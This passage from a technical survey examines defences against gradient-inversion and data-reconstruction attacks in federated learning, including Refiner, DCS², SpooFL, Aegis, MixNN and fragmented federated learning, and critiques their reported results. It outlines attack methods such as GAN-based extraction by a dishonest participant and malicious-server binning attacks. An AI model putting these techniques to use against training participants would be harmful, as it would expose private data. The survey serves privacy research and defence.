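| TinyImageNet, Imprint | SSIM 1.00, 0.79 | 66.4%, 65.7% | 73.9%, 59.9% |

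Accuracy on new images hardly changed, but on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the model became much worse at classifying the protected images themselves, which suggests that it learned less from them. That could matter if the sensitive images are also unusual, because the other parties may have nothing similar.

An SSIM of 0.79 is still high, so DCS² only partly blocked the malicious server. It still did better than Soteria, a defence that prunes the gradient of one layer. Soteria gave no protection in that test, but it was closer to DCS² on the other datasets, with a PSNR of 9.7 on MNIST and 8.9 on CelebA.

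The party can't save much work by adding fewer concealed samples, because the reconstructions then stay close to the original images. With one concealed sample for every ten sensitive images, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.92, and with one for every five, 0.86. With one for every sensitive image, the SSIM on MNIST was 0.17. A training round on TinyImageNet took 172 seconds with DCS² and 102 seconds without a defence.

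Wu, Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could identify the concealed samples, for instance by modifying the model to reconstruct them, and then filter them out. A sample that started as noise should be particularly easy to pick out. They also report that the generative and Imprint attacks still recovered facial outlines and some vague information.

### Pushing images towards noise

*Refiner* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the private image in the training batch with a substitute called robust data. It keeps the true label and minimises a utility measure minus β times a privacy measure.

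The utility measure is the squared difference between the two gradients, with more weight on important parameters. A parameter in layer i has the weight |gradient · value · 0.95^i|, so large parameters with large gradients count most, and earlier layers count slightly more than later ones. The model kept 90.7% of its normal accuracy with the full weight, and 85.3% without the gradient and value terms.

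A small network measures privacy by estimating how much of an image is noise, and the party tries to make this estimate as high as possible. Fan and colleagues trained the network on public photographs mixed with known amounts of random noise. They had found plain pixel distance misleading, since shifting a picture by one pixel changes many values but hides nothing.

The party creates each substitute as follows:

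1. It mixes the private image with an equal share of random noise.
2. It adjusts the mixture for ten steps to improve both measures.
3. It computes the substitute's gradient and sends it if it lies within a distance t of the real gradient.
4. If the gradient is further away, the party moves it along a straight line towards the real gradient until the distance is t, and sends the result.

Suppose the real gradient is (3, 4), the substitute's gradient is (3, 6) and t is 0.5. The party sends (3, 4.5), which is much closer to the real gradient than to the substitute's and may not be the gradient of any image. Here Refiner works more like a defence that distorts the real gradient than one that replaces the data.

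The noise in the first step is essential because, when the search started from the private image alone, tiny changes were enough to make the noise-estimating network rate a perfectly clear picture as noise. The table shows the effect on LeNet when the attacker uses cosine-distance inversion. Without protection, LeNet reaches 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Noise in the starting mixture | PSNR of reconstructions | Share of normal accuracy kept |
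|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.2 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 16.5 | 95.5% |
| 50% (default) | 13.2 | 90.7% |
| 90% | 10.5 | 89.3% |

At the default setting, the model therefore lost about five percentage points of accuracy. Fan and colleagues consider an image private when its PSNR is below 15, and the default setting meets this criterion.

Refiner was tested against four inversion attacks on three image datasets, using gradients of single images early in training. Across LeNet, two ResNets and a vision transformer, it balanced PSNR and accuracy better than added noise, rounded gradients, pruning or Soteria. It also worked on text when the party replaced the numerical representations of words. On film-review sentences, one attack's recovery score (F1, which combines the precision and completeness of the recovered words) was 35.6% under Refiner, against about 50% under pruning or added noise, with model accuracy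 near 91% in all three. Against a malicious server that changed the model's parameters, the PSNR was around 14 under Refiner and 25 under added noise, but the model kept only about 80% of its normal accuracy.

On a ResNet-18, Refiner took 2.9 seconds per batch of 128 images, or 1.4 seconds if it started from the previous round's substitutes. Pruning took 0.09 seconds and Soteria took 21.8. Fan and colleagues call the computing time Refiner's main drawback. They estimate 18 to 28 seconds for a batch of 32 larger images on small devices, but this seems too low. They count one forward and one backward pass per image in each step, while their description of the method requires three of each, which would raise the estimate to between 55 and 85 seconds.

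### Which of the matching inputs is real?

All three methods rely on the attacker being unable to tell the private data from other inputs with a similar gradient. This works only if those other inputs are equally believable. Under Refiner, the party ensures that the private image's gradient is within t of the one it sends. The substitute may also meet this limit, but it looks like noise. An attacker who knows the defence can restrict the search to natural-looking images whose gradients lie within t, and the private image will be among them.

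The generative attack already searches in roughly this way. Fan and colleagues found that it performed about as well against Refiner as cosine-distance inversion, as measured by LPIPS. Refiner also leaves the true label in place, which helps such an attack. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) found that knowing the label narrows the set of possible images and significantly improves reconstruction with a generator. It suggested disguising labels as a defence. FedDef tries this, but without much success when there are only two classes.

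Fan and colleagues argue, with a proof, that the image an attacker recovers must be at least as far from the private image as the substitute is, apart from a small error in the attack itself. The proof assumes that only one input can produce a given gradient, so that inverting the substitute's gradient returns the substitute. But Refiner relies on two very different images having almost the same gradient, which would hardly be possible if that assumption were reliably true.

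Their measurements also seem to exceed the limit. The average squared difference between private images and substitutes was 0.084, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 10.8. The attack's error on undefended gradients was less than 0.001, so reconstructions should score no higher than 10.8. At the default setting they scored 13.2, so they were closer to the private images than the substitutes were. The comparison is rough, since an average of PSNR values is not the PSNR of an average error. But the difference is plausibly real, because the party moves some gradients back towards the real one, and the attack's bias towards smooth images may remove some of the noise. Even so, Fan and colleagues observed that the reconstructions resembled the substitutes, for instance in their green or blue tones.

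A better gradient match also tends to leak more, as it did in FedDef. Running Refiner's search for 20 steps instead of 5 raised the share of accuracy kept from 85.6% to 92.2% and the PSNR of the reconstructions from 13.05 to 13.45. The increase in PSNR is small, so the party gains far more accuracy than it loses in privacy, at least against an attacker who does not adapt.

Only the Refiner paper tests an attacker who knows how the defence works. This attacker knows how far the gradient it received is from the real one, and tries to find the real one. In two dimensions, the possible answers form a circle around the received gradient. With thousands of parameters there are vastly more, and the attacker can't tell from the distance alone which is right. Fan and colleagues had the attacker invert whichever answer its search found, which gave a PSNR of 10.4 to 10.7.

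That test is weak because the attacker did worse than the ordinary attack, which inverts the received gradient and reached 13.2 at the default setting. The attacker also ignored the most useful information, that the real gradient must come from a natural image with a known label. Almost none of the points on the circle would meet that condition.

Neither the generative attack nor the Imprint attack was designed with concealed samples in mind, though Wu, Hayat and colleagues describe both as adaptive. In a further test on MNIST, the attacker began its search from the average image of each class. The PSNR stayed at 7.9, so knowing roughly what the data looked like did not help. But this attacker did not look for two images per gradient and discard the fake one either. The FedDef paper reports no test against an attacker who knew the defence.

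An attacker could also train a network to undo the substitution. It would run the defence on its own auxiliary data to get pairs of images and protected gradients, then train the network to recover the images from the gradients. *SVDefense* (2025) notes that such learned attacks already exist for pruned and noisy gradients. Refiner seems a likely target because its substitutes start out as half private image and half noise, and networks can learn to remove noise.

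Such an attack may fail. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) tested a text defence called Ghost against five adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker trained a language model to turn obfuscated text back into the original. Most of the adaptive attacks recovered more than the standard ones, but on film-review sentences the word overlap between the recovered text and the original stayed at or below 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result does not carry over to images or traffic records, but it shows that this kind of test is feasible.

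Repeated use of the same data is another risk, and it is untested because the tests of these three defences all attacked one update at a time. A party that trains on an image in many rounds sends many gradients, each close to the image's real gradient in that round. The substitutes may differ from round to round, but the private image fits all of the gradients. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of repetition to defeat InstaHide. Larger batches would make it harder to tell which gradients share an image.

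No outside group seems to have published an attack designed for FedDef, DCS² or Refiner, and other researchers have rarely retested these defences. *SpooFL*, which proposes a decoy-image defence, used DCS² as a baseline. *CENSOR* (2025) compared its own defence with Soteria and other older methods, but with none of these three.

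## Decoy images made by a generator

Refiner's substitutes look like noise, so anyone who recovers one can tell it is not a private photograph. A trained image generator can produce more believable decoys. Attackers used generators before defenders did. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that a dishonest participant can train a generator during federated learning and use it to extract another participant's data.

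### An attack by another participant

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Their shared objective is

min over G, max over D: Σ log D(x) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z)))

where x stands for the real images. The discriminator increases the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator reduces it by producing images that score higher.

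Training a discriminator normally requires the real images. In federated learning, the attacker can use the shared model instead, because the other participants have already trained it on theirs. Suppose the victim has handwritten 3s and the attacker has none. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It downloads the shared model and keeps a copy as its discriminator.
2. It trains a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as 3s.
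3. It gives these images a false label, from a class that exists only for this purpose, trains its local model on them and sends the update.

The false label makes the victim reveal more. Once the shared model puts the attacker's crude 3s in the false class, the victim's next update has to train it to separate real 3s from crude ones, so the update contains finer detail about the real ones. The attacker uses that detail to improve its generator in the next round. The shared model thus acts as a discriminator, trained by the victim on real images and by the attacker on generated ones.

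Secure aggregation does not help, because the attacker needs only the combined model, which every participant receives.

In one experiment, each of 40 honest participants had photographs of a different person. The attacker had no photographs, but its generator still produced a good likeness of the targeted person. On MNIST, the attack worked even when participants exchanged only 10% of their parameters. The generated digits became good once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy, and they were clearer with the false label than without it. Hitaj and colleagues judged these results by eye.

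They also tested differential privacy. The attack still worked at ε = 10 and ε = 100 per shared parameter, but those settings provide almost no privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.01 the generator failed, but the shared model also learned nothing. They concluded that the attack works whenever the model learns. They thought differential privacy would stop it if it covered all of a participant's data rather than one record at a time, but they did not know how to build such a system.

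The generator produces typical members of a class, not copies of particular images. A typical image of the digit 3 reveals little about anyone, but if all the images in a class are of one person, a typical image shows that person's face.

### Blending private images with generated ones

A defence called Anti-GAN tries to make the typical image unrecognisable. The victim trains its own generator on its private images. The generated images should match the private ones in the features that the first layer of a standard image network extracts, so that they remain useful for training. The victim also makes them look noisy by pushing the variance of the pixels in each small window towards a target. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the private images had a variance of about 0.2, and the chosen target was 0.5.

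The victim then blends each private image x with a generated image x′ of the same class:

x̂ = μ · x + (1 − μ) · x′

At the recommended setting, μ = 0.5, a private pixel of 0.4 and a generated pixel of −0.6 blend to −0.1. Both images belong to the same class, so the label stays the same and does not reveal the blending weights, as an ordinary MixUp label such as (0.7, 0.3) would. The victim blends each private image only once, to avoid the repetition that exposed InstaHide's images.

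The designers tested Anti-GAN with two participants, a victim and an attacker, who each held half of the classes. They measured the accuracy loss as a share of the original accuracy and used SSIM to compare the attacker's images with the private ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost with Anti-GAN | SSIM with Anti-GAN | Accuracy lost at ε = 8 | SSIM at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.6% | 0.30 | 2.3% | 0.54 |
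| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.9% | 0.29 | 7.4% | 0.39 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.0% | 0.14 | 2.5% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 0.09 | 20.7% | 0.15 |

The low SSIM on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of privacy. The designers compared each generated image with every private image of its class, and even two photographs of different dogs have little in common patch by patch. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, scored only 0.16 on the same test, although it offers little privacy. The MNIST result is more informative because handwritten examples of the same digit look alike, and dropout scored 0.56 on that dataset.

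Another test checked whether the face images that Anti-GAN itself generates still reveal details such as glasses. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs were much less certain about these images. For glasses, the entropy of their predictions was 0.19 on real images and 0.56 on Anti-GAN's, while a 50/50 prediction would have an entropy of 0.69. But half of each blend still comes from a private photograph, and the designers did not test whether an attacker who knew about Anti-GAN could recover such details by training classifiers on blended images.

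Anti-GAN also blurred the results of gradient inversion. The attacker recovered the training images accurately, but those were the blends.

### Decoys from unrelated classes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed FedADG in *Defense Scheme of Federated Learning Based on GAN*. The party computes the gradient for its final update on generated images instead of its private ones, and adds noise. However, as Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026) point out in *SpooFL*, the party trains the generator on its private data. The decoys therefore show the private classes, and some may be nearly identical to private images.

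SpooFL instead uses a generator that has never seen the private data. In the experiments, this was R3GAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and the aim was to make an attacker believe that the parties were working on a different task. The party prepares its decoys before federated training begins:

1. It lists the ImageNet classes that overlap with its private classes and excludes them.
2. It runs each private image through an ImageNet classifier and assigns it the most likely class that remains. For example, if a truck scores 0.6 for "pickup", 0.2 for "mobile home" and 0.1 for "barn", and the party has excluded pickups, the decoy will be a mobile home.
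3. It gives the generator that class and a latent vector, and gets a decoy image.
4. It adjusts the latent vectors over 200 steps, so that a model trained on the decoys develops in the same way as one trained on the private images.

The last step minimises the trajectory loss

L(z) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖θ_decoy(t + n) − θ_private(t + m)‖²

where θ_decoy and θ_private are the states of the two models after a given number of passes through their data, T is the number of passes compared, and n and m allow one model to run ahead of the other. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training on private images takes them to (1, 2) and then (1.5, 2.5), while training on decoys takes them to (0.8, 2.1) and then (1.4, 2.7). Each pair of states differs by a squared distance of 0.05, so the loss is 0.05. The party adjusts the latent vectors to reduce it further.

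SpooFL searches for a set of images that affects the whole of training much as the private images would, whereas FedDef, DCS² and Refiner search for a substitute with a suitable gradient at one moment. Baglin and colleagues report reducing hundreds of thousands of private images to as few as 100 decoys. The party trains on the decoys, so an attacker who inverts its updates should recover images of mobile homes. An attack that can certify that an image was in the batch would not expose the deception, because the decoys were in the batch.

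### How a model learns trucks from mobile homes

It seems odd that a model could learn to recognise trucks without seeing one. Baglin and colleagues explain it by comparison with adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For a small change η to an image x, a network's score g changes by roughly

g(x + η) − g(x) ≈ ∇g(x) · η

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the score changes by 0.1 per unit of each value, shifting every value by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by about 3.1. Nobody would notice the shift, but it could easily change the predicted class.

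A decoy image looks different from the real training images but has a similar effect on the network, whereas an adversarial example looks like the original image but has a different effect. An image influences training only through its effect on the parameters, so a model can learn to recognise trucks from a picture of a mobile home labelled as a truck, if the picture moves the parameters as real trucks would. The party can find pictures that come close to matching this effect by varying the generator's latent vectors.

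This is an intuition rather than a proof, and the match is imperfect. The planned path also depends on training starting and continuing as it did in the party's own rehearsal. But the server averages in other parties' updates after every round, so the shared model may drift from that path.

### SpooFL's results

To measure whether an attacker could still recognise the private class, Baglin and colleagues introduced Private Leakage Confidence (PLC). They run each reconstruction through a classifier trained on the private dataset, take the probability it gives to the true class, average these probabilities, and multiply by the number of classes:

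PLC = (C / B) · Σᵢ f(x*ᵢ) · yᵢ

C is the number of classes, B the number of images, f(x*ᵢ) the list of probabilities for reconstruction i, and yᵢ its true label. A lower score means better privacy. With ten classes, the score is 10 if the classifier always gives the true class a probability of 100%, and 1 if it gives every class 10%. The untouched private images of CIFAR-10 scored 3.843, because the classifier gave the true class an average probability of 38%. The useful range in this test is therefore only about 1 to 3.8.

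The main test used a ResNet-18 trained with FedAvg. The attack, SME, estimates a party's intermediate models from local training by mixing the parameters from before and after that training, then searches for images that fit.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy | SSIM | PSNR | PLC | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.609 | 19.1 | 3.832 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 63% | 0.273 | 13.5 | 2.353 | 1.02 |
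| Clipped updates | 66% | 0.460 | 16.8 | 3.126 | 1.03 |
| DCS | 60% | 0.155 | 12.2 | 1.822 | 4.18 |
| FedADG | 65% | 0.182 | 12.3 | 2.651 | 1.30 |
| SpooFL | 63% | 0.139 | 11.5 | 1.689 | 1.00 |

SpooFL gave the best SSIM, PSNR and PLC, but it lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, as much as Gaussian noise did. FedADG's accuracy was two points higher than SpooFL's, but its PLC was also much higher, as one would expect if its decoys show the private classes. DCS, the concealed-sample defence from Wu, Hayat and colleagues, came close to SpooFL on privacy but lowered accuracy by 13 points. In its designers' own CIFAR-10 test, which used different training conditions, the loss was less than one point.

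A PLC of 1.689 is still above the 1 that a uniform guess would give. The classifier gave the true class an average probability of 17%, so some trace of that class seems to remain in the reconstructions. This may be because the party picks the most similar class available for each private image.

On STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes, the lead mostly disappeared:

| Defence on STL-10 | Model accuracy | SSIM | PSNR | PLC |
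|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.486 | 17.0 | 3.478 |
| Gaussian noise | 48% | 0.190 | 13.2 | 1.700 |
| Clipped updates | 50% | 0.297 | 13.8 | 1.765 |
| Sparsified updates | 44% | 0.159 | 12.5 | 1.493 |
| DCS | 45% | 0.154 | 12.1 | 1.657 |
| SpooFL | 48% | 0.140 | 12.6 | 1.699 |

SpooFL had the best SSIM, but its accuracy and PLC were practically the same as Gaussian noise's, and both DCS and sparsification had a lower PLC. Baglin and colleagues left FedADG out of this test because they had no effective generator for it.

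PLC can also be low because the attack itself failed. Against an older attack, GradInversion, SpooFL reduced PLC from 0.864 to 0.165 on CIFAR-10. But the undefended reconstructions already scored below a uniform guess and had an SSIM of 0.078, so the attack recovered little even without SpooFL. Against a third attack, DLF, which simulates the party's local training, PLC fell only from 2.392 to 1.891.

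The relative training time of 1.00 does not include preparation. Before federated learning starts, the party must train a model on all its private data to record the path, then repeatedly train on the decoys while adjusting them. The decoys also suit only the network used to make them, so changing the architecture means preparing new ones. But once made, a small set of decoys takes less time to train on than the full dataset. With few training images, SpooFL's accuracy was competitive with that of training on real images, but real images gave better accuracy as their number grew.

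### What the final model still reveals

SpooFL works best against an attacker who believes the reconstructed images are real. Baglin and colleagues assume that the attacker may not know the task or what the class labels mean. This could be true of an eavesdropper, but whoever runs the server normally coordinates the training and would notice that images of mobile homes don't belong in a project about trucks.

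Even an eavesdropper who suspects decoys could check for them by running public photographs of many kinds of object through the intercepted model and noting which output responds to which kind. A model that classifies 63% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly will often give the same output for different trucks, so this check would expose the real task without any gradient inversion.

The attacker could then use the generator attack. It relies on the shared model's accuracy rather than on recovering anyone's training batch, so training on decoys does not remove the information it uses. Hitaj and colleagues argue that every accurate classifier is vulnerable, since a model that learns to separate classes also learns something about what they look like. They also note that searching for images that a model classifies confidently can produce meaningless patterns. The attack might produce poor likenesses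 from SpooFL's less accurate model, but SpooFL's tests did not include it.

Individual private images are probably safer than the task, because a hundred decoys can hardly preserve the details of many thousands of photographs. But the party chose those decoys by fitting them to its private data, and nobody has shown how much they reveal about a single record. Baglin and colleagues did not test membership inference on the final model. They also did not test an attacker who runs SpooFL on their own auxiliary data and trains a network to recognise the hidden link between decoys and private classes.

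### Hiding scans among generated ones

*Aegis* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence for hospitals that train a diagnostic model under a malicious server. The server can change the model it sends out, and the hospitals may not notice. The defence uses generated images to add clutter to the update rather than to disguise the task.

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers an example only if no other example activates that neuron. An attack called Robbing the Fed overcomes this limit with a fully connected layer in which each neuron responds to images above a certain brightness. Suppose three images have a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three neurons have thresholds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron responds to all three images and the second to the brighter two. If each image contributes with the same weight c, subtracting the second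 neuron's gradients from the first's leaves c · x₁ for the weights and c for the bias, where x₁ is the darkest image. Dividing c · x₁ by c recovers that image exactly.

Each gap between neighbouring thresholds works as a bin, and the server recovers any image that is alone in its bin. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, since summing updates over several hospitals has the same effect as using a larger batch. But if a generated image d falls into the same bin as x₁, the calculation gives their average, (x₁ + d) / 2.

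With Aegis, each hospital uses a public image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, to make scans for the diagnoses or organs in its own data, and discards any that differ too much from its real scans. It then trains on its real scans as usual, but after each pass it takes one extra training step on the whole generated set, so the update it sends combines the effects of the real and generated scans.

The defence has several conditions:

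- The real batch and the generated set together must outnumber the bins. In the main tests, the hospital had a batch of 64 real images and 2,048 generated ones, against 1,024 bins.
- The generated scans must resemble the real ones. Otherwise they may fall into different bins or teach the model the wrong thing.
- The generated scans must carry enough weight in the update. If the hospital averaged the gradients within each set, one of 2,048 generated scans would count for only 1/32 as much as one of 64 real scans, and a bin with one of each would return a picture that was 97% real. The paper's description leaves the weighting unclear, although its results suggest that the blending worked.

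Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested Aegis with 100 parties on small versions of chest X-rays, abdominal CT scans and images of colon tissue. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 18. Each cell shows the share of images that Robbing the Fed recovered, followed by the model's accuracy.

| Generated images | Chest X-rays | Abdominal CT | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1%, 55.8% | 82.8%, 58.6% | 78.1%, 57.3% |
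| 512 | 50.0%, 56.0% | 47.8%, 58.8% | 44.3%, 57.5% |
| 1,024 | 27.0%, 55.9% | 27.3%, 59.0% | 24.5%, 57.6% |
| 1,536 | 16.2%, 55.7% | 17.7%, 58.9% | 15.2%, 57.4% |
| 2,048 | 9.5%, 55.5% | 11.6%, 58.8% | 9.4%, 57.2% |

The decoy images barely changed accuracy, while pruning 80% of the gradient lowered it by about four percentage points. But the models were not very accurate to begin with, so it is unclear whether a stronger diagnostic model would keep its accuracy too. The choice of generator made little difference, as the attack recovered between 8.8% and 12.8% of the images with three others.

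The same tests included the identical-label batches from Eloul and colleagues, combined with their squared-error loss. This defence gave almost no protection, since the server still recovered 75% to 86% of the images. That makes sense because the attack sorts images by brightness, and scans with the same diagnosis can differ in brightness.

### The images that remain alone

A real scan can still have no generated scan in its bin when the generated images outnumber the bins. With 1,024 generated images, the hospital already meets that condition, yet the server recovered about a quarter of the real scans. If the images fell into the bins at random, a real scan would have no generated scan in its bin about 37% of the time with 1,024 generated images and 14% with 2,048. The measured recovery rates fall in much the same way, so adding images gradually lowers the risk but never removes it.

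Average quality scores can hide a defence's failure on individual images. On CIFAR-10, Aegis reduced the share of recovered images from 87.5% to 12.5% and the average SSIM from 0.96 to 0.40. But the images that the server did recover had an average SSIM of 0.99, so the defence did almost nothing to protect them.

Repeated rounds could increase the risk. The hospital reuses the same generated scans, but a malicious server could sort images by a different property each time. If a scan had an independent 10% chance of being alone in each round, the server would have a 65% chance of recovering it at least once in ten rounds. The reported tests generally covered only the first round.

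The server could also add more bins, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital would then need more generated images. Each image takes about five seconds to make, so 2,048 images take nearly three hours, though the hospital has to make them only once. Keeping the same ratio of images to bins with 8,192 bins would take about 23 hours. The hospital could count the neurons in the model it receives, but it might not have enough images ready.

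They argue that a server cannot separate the blends because it does not know which images went into each bin. They did not test a server that tries to separate them, for instance by using the same public generator to guess what the generated half looks like. They also did not test the peeling attack from Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, whose reported successes were on far smaller batches than the 2,112 images here.

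Aegis also does not hide what kind of data the hospital has. A blend of two chest X-rays still looks like a chest X-ray. The hospital generates scans only for conditions in its own records, so the labels in its update still reveal those conditions.

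## Mixing and masking model parameters

Aegis hides a hospital's scans among generated ones. Parties can also hide their updates among each other's by exchanging parts of them before sending anything to the server. They train on their real data, and the server can still compute the same average.

### Why swapping leaves the average unchanged

Suppose two parties train a model with four parameters. After local training, party A has (2, 4, 1, 3) and party B has (6, 0, 5, 7). They swap their second and fourth entries, so the server receives:

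- (2, 0, 1, 7) from A
- (6, 4, 5, 3) from B

The average is (4, 2, 3, 5) with or without the swap, because each position still holds the same two numbers. After the swap, however, each vector contains values from both parties. If the server only averages the vectors, mixing does not reduce accuracy.

The standard procedure gives more weight to parties with more examples, which complicates swapping slightly. If A has 100 examples and B has 300, the second entry should be 0.25 · 4 + 0.75 · 0 = 1. After the swap, the server would compute 0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 4 = 3. The parties can avoid this error if each multiplies its parameters by its number of examples before the swap. The server then adds up what it receives and divides by 400, the total number of examples.

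### Mixing whole layers in a proxy

Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues (2021), in *MIXNN*, put a proxy between the parties and the server. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read directly. The parties encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can open them. The proxy then does the following:

1. It decrypts each update and stores each layer in a separate list.
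2. Once the lists are full, it takes one random entry from each list and sends the combination to the server as a single update.
3. It fills the gaps with the layers of the next update to arrive.

The server might therefore receive a first layer from one hospital joined to a second layer from another. The proof that the average stays the same assumes that the proxy waits for every party and uses every layer exactly once. Some layers are still in the lists described above when the last update arrives, so the proxy must send those too before the round ends.

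Boutet and colleagues tested MixNN against attribute inference, in which the server tries to learn a party's attribute that is unrelated to the task, such as the gender of a phone's owner. Their attack, ∇Sim, needs auxiliary data that includes the attribute. For gender, the server trains one reference model on women's data and one on men's, then uses cosine similarity to check which one a party's update is closer to. In the active version, the server also sends the parties a model halfway between the two references, which makes the difference easier to detect.

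The table shows the active attack's accuracy after four or five rounds without a defence. The server had auxiliary data from four fifths of the users.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Attack accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise objects | Which of three groups of classes the party favours | 100% | 33% |
| MotionSense | Recognise activities from phone sensors | Gender | about 80% | 50% |
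| MobiAct | Recognise activities from phone sensors | Gender | about 94% | 50% |
| LFW | Detect smiles | Gender | about 66% | 50% |

With MixNN, the attack did little better than guessing on all four datasets, and the model was as accurate as without it. Adding Gaussian noise to the updates instead leaked more information and lowered model accuracy by about 10% on average.

The test is less demanding than it looks, because ∇Sim treats each mixed update as if it came from one person. An update with three layers from women and two from men has no single gender to infer. A server that knew about MixNN would examine each layer separately, and MixNN leaves every layer intact. If the first layer is fully connected, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient can still recover a training example, and the last layer still leaks labels. The server would not know whose data these were unless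 the data identified the person, as a photograph of a face would.

The server could also try to reassemble the original updates. For each party, Boutet and colleagues counted how many others had a very close update, and they found at least a few in every case. They take this as a sign that reassembly would be difficult, but they did not attempt it.

MixNN also requires trust in the hardware. Enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access, and a compromised proxy would expose every party's complete update. Programs can use only 96 MB of the enclave's memory, and an update from the small CIFAR-10 network took up 26.9 MB, so only three updates fit at once. With more parties, the proxy has to keep encrypted layers outside the enclave, where the operator can watch which ones it fetches. Boutet and colleagues suggest disguising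 these accesses with a technique called oblivious RAM. They also make the proxy spend the same time on every update. The proxy adds little delay. It took 0.19 seconds to decrypt and store an update, and mixing took 0.03 seconds on average.

Unlike secure aggregation, the proxy has the advantage of not needing the server's cooperation. Parties only need to send their traffic through it. Boutet and colleagues argue that a server that wants to spy on the parties would never adopt a protocol that prevents it from doing so.

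### Exchanging encrypted fragments

Fragmented federated learning (FFL), which Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning*, needs no proxy. Parties pair up and swap about half of their parameters directly, in encrypted form:

1. A and B agree on a secret number through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which works even if others can read their messages. From this number, both generate the same random mask, with a 0 or a 1 for each parameter.
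2. Each party covers its update with a pad, a long string of random bits generated from a short seed. It encrypts the seed so that only the server can read it, and sends the covered update and the encrypted seed to its partner.
3. A keeps its own parameters where the mask is 0 and takes B's where the mask is 1. B does the same with A's. A second pad lets each party cancel the half it does not need without seeing it.
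4. Each party sends its mixed update, still covered by the partner's pad, to the server along with the partner's encrypted seed. The server regenerates the pad and removes it.

In the four-parameter example, the mask 0, 1, 0, 1 produces the swap shown. Neither party sees the other's parameters, but each learns half of the partner's pad, so the pad must come from a generator whose remaining output nobody can predict from that half.

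Because the mask is random, each of A's parameters stays in A's mixed update with probability 1/2. The probability that a given set of u parameters all stay is therefore (1/2)^u, or about one in a thousand for 10 parameters and one in a million for 20. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that mixing effectively separates updates from the parties that made them.

Swapping also lets a malicious party spoil its partner's update as well as its own. FFL counters this with reputations. In each round, the server checks whether the length of each mixed update is close to the median length, and whether the update's last layer points in the same direction as the median last layer. Parties whose updates score in the lowest quarter lose reputation. The server stops selecting parties with a low reputation and gives their updates little or no weight. It also tells each party its reputation, so that the party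 can keep its own record of partners and refuse those that have sent it bad fragments.

In the main test of this system, a fifth of the parties attacked by adding random noise to their updates. The ranges cover two ways of combining this attack with the swap.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attack | FFL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income records) | 82.6% | 75.1% | 82.8–82.9% |
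| MNIST | 96.7% | 9.7% | 96.6–96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 10.0% | 79.3–79.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.6% | 67.7% | 87.5–88.2% |

FFL also worked against attackers who labelled cats as dogs. With plain averaging, the attack raised the share of cats that the CIFAR-10 model classified as dogs from 14.5% to 29.3%. With FFL, the share was between 13.2% and 15.0%.

The reputations undermine the claim that mixing has no drawbacks. Once the server weights the updates by reputation, a swapped parameter gets the weight of the party that sent it instead of the party that trained it. About a quarter of the parties also lose their influence even if everyone is honest. The effect was small in the experiments, but Jebreel and colleagues had divided the data among the parties at random, so all the honest updates were similar. They left uneven data for future work. With such data, a hospital might lose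 reputation because its patients are unusual.

The method requires little computation. With a 15-million-parameter image network, mixing took each party about 1.3 seconds per round. For 100 updates, the server took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 for plain averaging and 28 for Multi-Krum, a common robust aggregation rule. Communication adds more time, because each party sends or receives six updates per round instead of two. Jebreel and colleagues estimate that this takes 287 seconds per round at average mobile internet speeds, instead of 70.

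### What a mixed update still reveals

Jebreel and colleagues argue that a server cannot infer membership from a mixed update. The usual attack runs a record through a party's model and examines the loss, the gradient and the outputs of the inner layers. These values are meaningless in a mixed model, so the attack fails. They did not test a membership attack, but they did test cosine-distance inversion, which recovered recognisable images from ordinary gradients and only noise from mixed ones.

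Both the argument and the experiment assume an attacker who treats the mixed update as if it came from one party. A cleverer server might work out which party each parameter came from. The (1/2)^u result doesn't rule this out, because it only gives the chance that certain parameters stay with their sender.

Suppose, for example, that A and B each train on one example, and the server knows they are partners. The last layer's weight gradient for class 1 is (−0.8, −1.6) for A and (0.6, 0.2) for B. They swap the second entries, so the server sees (−0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, −1.6). But after ReLU, all the entries in a row must have the same sign, and the sign rule for labels relies on this. Both mixed rows break the pattern, so the server can detect the swap and reverse it. Averaging over many examples would blur the pattern, and it is unclear how much of it would remain in a real update.

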